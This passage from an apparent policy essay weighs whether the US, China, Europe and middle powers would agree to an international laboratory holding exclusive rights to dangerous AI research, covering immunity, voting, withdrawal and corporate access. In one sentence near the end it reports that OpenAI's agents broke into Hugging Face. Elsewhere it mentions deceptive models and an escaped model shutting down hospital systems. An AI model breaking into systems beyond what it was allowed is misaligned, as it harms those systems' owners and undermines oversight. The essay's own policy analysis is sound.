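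In return for joining, the American government would get a lawful view of some Chinese research that its spies now have to look for, and a rule under which a deceptive model in any Chinese company would be a violation. It doesn't seem to want that trade at present. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI at the United Nations in September 2026, according to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute. In November he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, says that staying ahead is the best defence against Chinese models that attackers use. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general.)

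Trump has also spoken more mildly about regulation. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that after meeting the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in November, Trump told a reporter that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He seems to object mainly to global bodies and lost revenue. A laboratory that only studied existing models would cost companies little, but the ban on dangerous research elsewhere could cost them a great deal.

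If the agreement took the form of a treaty, two-thirds of the senators voting would also have to approve it. Some members of Congress want to go much further than the President. VOA quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who wants to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. But she sits in the House, which doesn't vote on treaties.

The June 2026 order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models is the best evidence of how the US government might treat a multinational staff. It covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order, the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic then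 disabled the models for all customers instead of sorting them by nationality. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) reports that the company called the order a misunderstanding and was working to restore access.

American law can treat letting a foreigner use controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. A Canadian researcher would therefore need permission whether the laboratory was in Maryland or Geneva, because the June order made no exception for allies. The government also said it worried that users could get around the models' safeguards, and the laboratory's staff would routinely remove them. One letter from the Commerce Department could stop most of the research unless a treaty exempted the staff from such orders in advance. Congress would probably have to write that exemption into American law.

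American negotiators would probably also demand a site in the United States or an allied country, a say in who could work there, and the right to hold back findings about weaknesses in American models.

### China

China has put its diplomatic effort into another kind of institution. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in Shanghai. The signatories include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026), which notes that China first proposed the organisation a year earlier. In *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports that Xi called it an answer to the Global South. WAICO's declared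 purpose is to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", which does not include running a laboratory or limiting anyone's AI training.

At the conference that followed, Xi objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI and to putting one country's security above that of others, as the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). At the time, American export controls limited the chips China could buy. The same objection would apply to a laboratory where American officials decided which foreigners could see which models.

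China might gain more than the United States from a laboratory that studied everybody's models, which gives China a good reason to join and the United States a good reason to hesitate. American companies keep most of their strongest models closed, while anyone can download many of the leading Chinese ones. American researchers can already test those Chinese models, but Chinese researchers can't remove the refusal training from a closed American model or examine its weights.

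China would have to surrender its chance of catching up. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports the view of Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, that China is close enough to believe it still can. That belief would make its government much less likely to accept a freeze. China would also have to admit inspectors to data centres that it may use for military work.

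China would probably demand chips first. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Such rules might apply to a researcher in Beijing who logged in to the laboratory's computers. Chinese negotiators would presumably want the controls lifted before China stopped training, while American negotiators would want to lift them only after inspectors had confirmed that it had stopped. Baruch and Gromyko had a similar disagreement over which step should come first.

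### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China do talk about AI. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with another exchange due by November (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry described the same two arrangements (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).

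In November, Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such an exchange would be closer to the laboratory's subject than anything else the two governments have announced, but officials can compare testing methods without showing each other a model.

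Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. There seems to be no public account of a formal session of the dialogue that month. The leaders' next meeting was due at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

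The experts VOA interviewed about the dialogue expected a system for reporting incidents, but no technological cooperation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that even for this, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on when to warn each other. McGuire thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. If he is right, a joint laboratory is far from achievable for now.

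### Europe, Britain and the middle powers

In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission endorsed a statement on advanced AI by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) urges UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Such an institution would resemble the IAEA more than CERN, and the leaders did not ask for a laboratory. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, said he would prefer an IAEA-like body inside the United Nations but wanted to keep other options open, as the Romanian outlet DCNews reported in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

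The European Union would gain access to closed models that its companies can't match, and would give up little frontier research of its own. The Commission signed, but member governments are less united. Eight of the 27 were among the first to sign, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, but not France, Italy or Poland. EU law leaves national security to each member state, so a treaty that covered cyberattack research would probably need the consent of all 27. They would likely demand a European site or a share of the senior posts.

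Britain did not sign at first either. It has more to lose from an exclusive laboratory than most countries without a leading AI company, because its government institute already tests unreleased American models. Under a single-site rule, the institute would have to send its most sensitive work abroad, and probably some of its best people. In exchange, a treaty could give Britain a right to results for which it now depends on American goodwill. That seems a reasonable bargain as long as the right is enforceable and the United States cannot suspend it.

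Middle powers, countries with some influence but no leading AI company, would mainly give up the option to do frontier training later. Kenya, for instance, has none to stop, but a future government might want some. In return, these states would receive warnings about the models their hospitals and banks use. The September statement opposes widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and WAICO's founders make a similar promise, which China has backed with 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. Warnings alone would seem a small benefit by comparison, so middle powers would probably also demand staff posts, computing time or help repairing their models. They need not choose between the two camps, since Kazakhstan has both joined WAICO and signed the September statement.

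A few of these states have real bargaining power. Forethought points out that countries essential to making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, could threaten to withhold equipment from the United States or sell it to China. Such threats sound far-fetched now, but Forethought argues that governments would behave differently if they expected another country to build AGI soon. It also argues that the threats needn't be very credible if the request is modest, and a seat at a testing laboratory is fairly modest.

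### The host state and legal immunity

The host would gain skilled jobs, prestige and perhaps protection, since other members would have an interest in its safety. It would also become a target for spies and saboteurs. Singapore, which the MAGIC proposal suggests as a host, signed the September statement, but there is no sign that it has offered a site. A small neutral state would be less tempted than a great power to seize the models, but it would struggle to stop a great power from taking them.

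A host country can put pressure on an institution without using force. In 1988, the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the UN General Assembly moved a meeting to Geneva so that he could address it. A laboratory full of specialised chips couldn't move temporarily like that. In early 2022, France's nuclear regulator held up the assembly of ITER's reactor over unanswered safety questions. It had the power to do so because the project had agreed to follow French nuclear safety law. That delay was arguably a good use of a host's power. The laboratory's founders would want the host to be able to stop a dangerous experiment but not to choose which countries' scientists could work there.

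International organisations usually have legal immunity. The host country's police may not enter the premises without the director's permission, courts may not seize the organisation's files, and staff are immune from prosecution for their official acts. The laboratory would need the first two protections, because otherwise a local judge could order it to hand over a model's weights.

Full immunity would leave people harmed by the laboratory with no way to claim compensation. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people, and American courts held that the UN's immunity protected it from the victims' lawsuit. If an escaped model shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could also be unable to claim compensation. The founders could avoid this by creating a compensation fund and an independent panel to hear claims, without giving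 courts access to the model's weights. They should also require the director to waive immunity for anyone investigators suspect of stealing a model, because otherwise a spy could be safer from prosecution in the laboratory than at a private company.

### Two designs for membership

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that an AI race is dangerous because a country has a reason to attack if its rival is about to win permanent military superiority. They reject disarmament as a solution. A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools, but a country that gives up frontier AI also loses new medicines and economic growth. However, a country can share a model and still use it, which isn't true of a missile.

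Under one proposal, two leading AI companies, one American and one Chinese, would merge into a single laboratory, and both governments would direct their AI spending to it. The laboratory would build one base model and adapt it into two versions, one suited to each country's political values. The two countries would split inference computing, the computing that runs finished models, about equally, because a country running one ten-thousandth as many copies of a model as the other would gain little from owning it.

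If the American share of 75% and the Chinese share of 15% applied to inference, an equal division would give each country 45%. The United States would give up two-fifths of its capacity, and China's would triple. Goldstein and Salib don't explain why an American president would agree to this while the United States was well ahead. Their argument is stronger if the two countries are nearly level, or if the leading country fears an attack.

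Forethought begins with what the United States might accept. It models the project on Intelsat, an organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, in which the United States initially held about 61% of the votes. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four matter to the chip supply. Members would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft. China could join later, but not as a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would refuse that.

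| | Joint US-China laboratory | Coalition of democracies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Need not fear a secret Chinese breakthrough, but gives up its lead | Keeps a majority of the votes and half the computing |
| China | Gets the best models and much more computing | Must stop frontier training, or lose AI-related trade with members |
| American allies | May have to live with rules that two superpowers wrote | Have some say in the largest decisions |
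| Other states | Have no promised share | Receive some profits and restricted access if they stop frontier training |

Neither design is well suited to a laboratory that only studies the dangers of AI. Goldstein and Salib's laboratory discourages secret programmes only while it has the world's best model, and this one would build no frontier models. It would also need a ban on frontier training elsewhere, which is close to the disarmament that they consider hopeless. Part of their argument still applies, because a country loses nothing by sharing a warning that a training method produces deceptive models, and both countries are safer for having it.

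Forethought expects the United States to join because it would share the costs, secure a supply of chips and largely control a monopoly. A testing laboratory would offer few of these attractions, since it would be cheap and earn no profits. The choice of members makes more sense, because governments that already exchange intelligence could more easily share results on cyberattacks. But a coalition could bar only its own members and states that wanted its benefits from doing exempt research. China would have little reason to close its laboratories in favour of one where the Americans had most of the votes, and a rule that left out China, the second-largest AI power, wouldn't make Chinese violations easier to prove.

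I think a study-only laboratory would need a membership closer to Goldstein and Salib's and a mandate much narrower than either proposal's. The exclusive rule would be meaningless unless both leading powers joined. Allies and middle powers could supply many of the staff, and would have good reason to publish warnings that either leading power preferred to hide.

### Voting and withdrawal

Under Forethought's voting rules, votes would follow investment. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, countries that obeyed the limits 10%, and later investors the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

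Companies could buy some of the remaining 23%, but their shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all of it and the project counted only voting shares, the American share would be 52/77, or about 67.5%. That is just over two-thirds, so only the requirement that the founders separately agree would restrain the United States. The draft treaty text in Forethought's appendix omits that requirement and, read literally, could let the United States amend the treaty alone. This is probably an oversight, since Forethought describes the plan as work in progress, but other governments' lawyers would quickly notice it.

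The founders of a study-only laboratory could give the leading powers a veto over the most dangerous experiments, and let an independent inspector publish violations without a vote. If the United States or China blocks an experiment, usually nothing dangerous happens, though the world may learn something later than it should. But an agreement that let either of them block an inspection or the announcement of a violation would protect whoever has the veto, which was Baruch's objection in 1946.

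Sanctions would be harder to agree on. China would have as much reason as the Soviet Union had to reject punishment by a majority made up of American allies, and the United States would be very unlikely to accept it from a majority made up of WAICO members. The founders might have to settle for automatic penalties within the laboratory, such as suspending a violator's staff and its access to results.

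A member must also be able to leave, or cautious governments won't join. North Korea shows the risk of allowing this. It built up its nuclear knowledge and equipment while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice to leave. It announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. A state that left the AI laboratory would take home whatever its scientists remembered, and could use it as soon as it had enough chips.

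The host's departure would be worse. In January 2025, the United States, which hosts one of the two authorised smallpox laboratories, gave a year's notice that it was leaving the World Health Organization. The organization that inspects the Atlanta laboratory thus lost the host country as a member. A treaty for the AI laboratory could require two years' notice and have inspectors remove or destroy the weights before the host's membership ended. It could also bind former members to keep the laboratory's secrets. These terms would not physically stop a determined host, but they would make a violation clear and give the other members time to respond.

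Forethought's draft has no withdrawal clause, but it describes the treaty as an interim arrangement that members would replace within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This expiry date might make joining easier, because a government that disliked its place in the ranking would know it could renegotiate.

### The companies that own the models

Companies own the closed models, so an agreement among governments might still leave the laboratory with none to test. Goldstein and Salib propose merging companies into the laboratory, while Forethought proposes hiring companies and selling them shares. A laboratory that only studied models could offer companies little profit and no contracts to build AGI, and its tests could embarrass a company or reveal how its model works.

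According to Aguirre, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Security Council in September 2026 that they wanted international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. They can support all of this without handing their model weights to a multinational staff. A company that handed over its weights voluntarily would take a risk that its competitors avoided.

Governments could remove that disadvantage by requiring companies to give the laboratory access to a frontier model before selling it. The leaders who signed the September statement already want mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. A large market such as the EU could impose this rule without American consent, though American companies might then release their best models elsewhere first, and the American government might forbid them to comply. In return for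 access, the laboratory could promise not to study a company's commercial methods, and members could limit the company's liability for flaws it reported promptly. These terms should be enough for a company that expects its government to require testing anyway, but one that thinks it is about to win the race would want much more.

### When governments might agree

No government appears to have endorsed an exclusive international laboratory for exempt research. The September signatories want standards and verification, WAICO's members have agreed to cooperate, and the United States and China have agreed to warn each other about incidents.

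Fear might change this, but it would have to be greater than it was in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and afterwards the two leading powers produced only a promise of more talks and a channel for warnings. A similar accident at a Chinese company might do more, because each government would then have seen that its own rules were not enough. It would also help if neither government expected to win soon. A government will probably refuse to stop if it thinks it is six months from gaining a decisive advantage or from catching up.

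Consent also depends on the order of steps, which negotiators can control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading state would gain 4 if both sides kept the agreement but lose 10 if it handed over everything and the other side cheated. It should agree only if it thinks the chance of compliance is above 10/14, or about 71%. If it can hand over a tenth first and stop at the first sign of cheating, it risks only 1, and a chance above 20% is enough. This assumes that a state that honours the first step will honour the rest, which is optimistic, because a state planning to cheat could wait until the last step.

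A model cannot usefully be handed over in parts, but governments could begin with the less valuable models. The laboratory could open with freely downloadable models, which need nobody's permission, and with both American and Chinese staff. Once the United States had changed its export rules, the laboratory could ask for closed models that companies had already replaced with better ones. Current models would come last. Until then, the laboratory would not be the only site for dangerous research, and national institutes would continue their own work.

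Governments would close their own exempt research only after the laboratory had met targets agreed in advance, such as approving experiments within two months, sending fixes to non-members and withstanding attacks by independent red teams. Each side would give up something at every stage. For example, the United States might license chips for the laboratory's Chinese staff in the same month that China first admitted inspectors to a large data centre. If either side stopped halfway, the other would have lost a few old models and some time, and the laboratory would still operate, though it would not be the only one doing this research.
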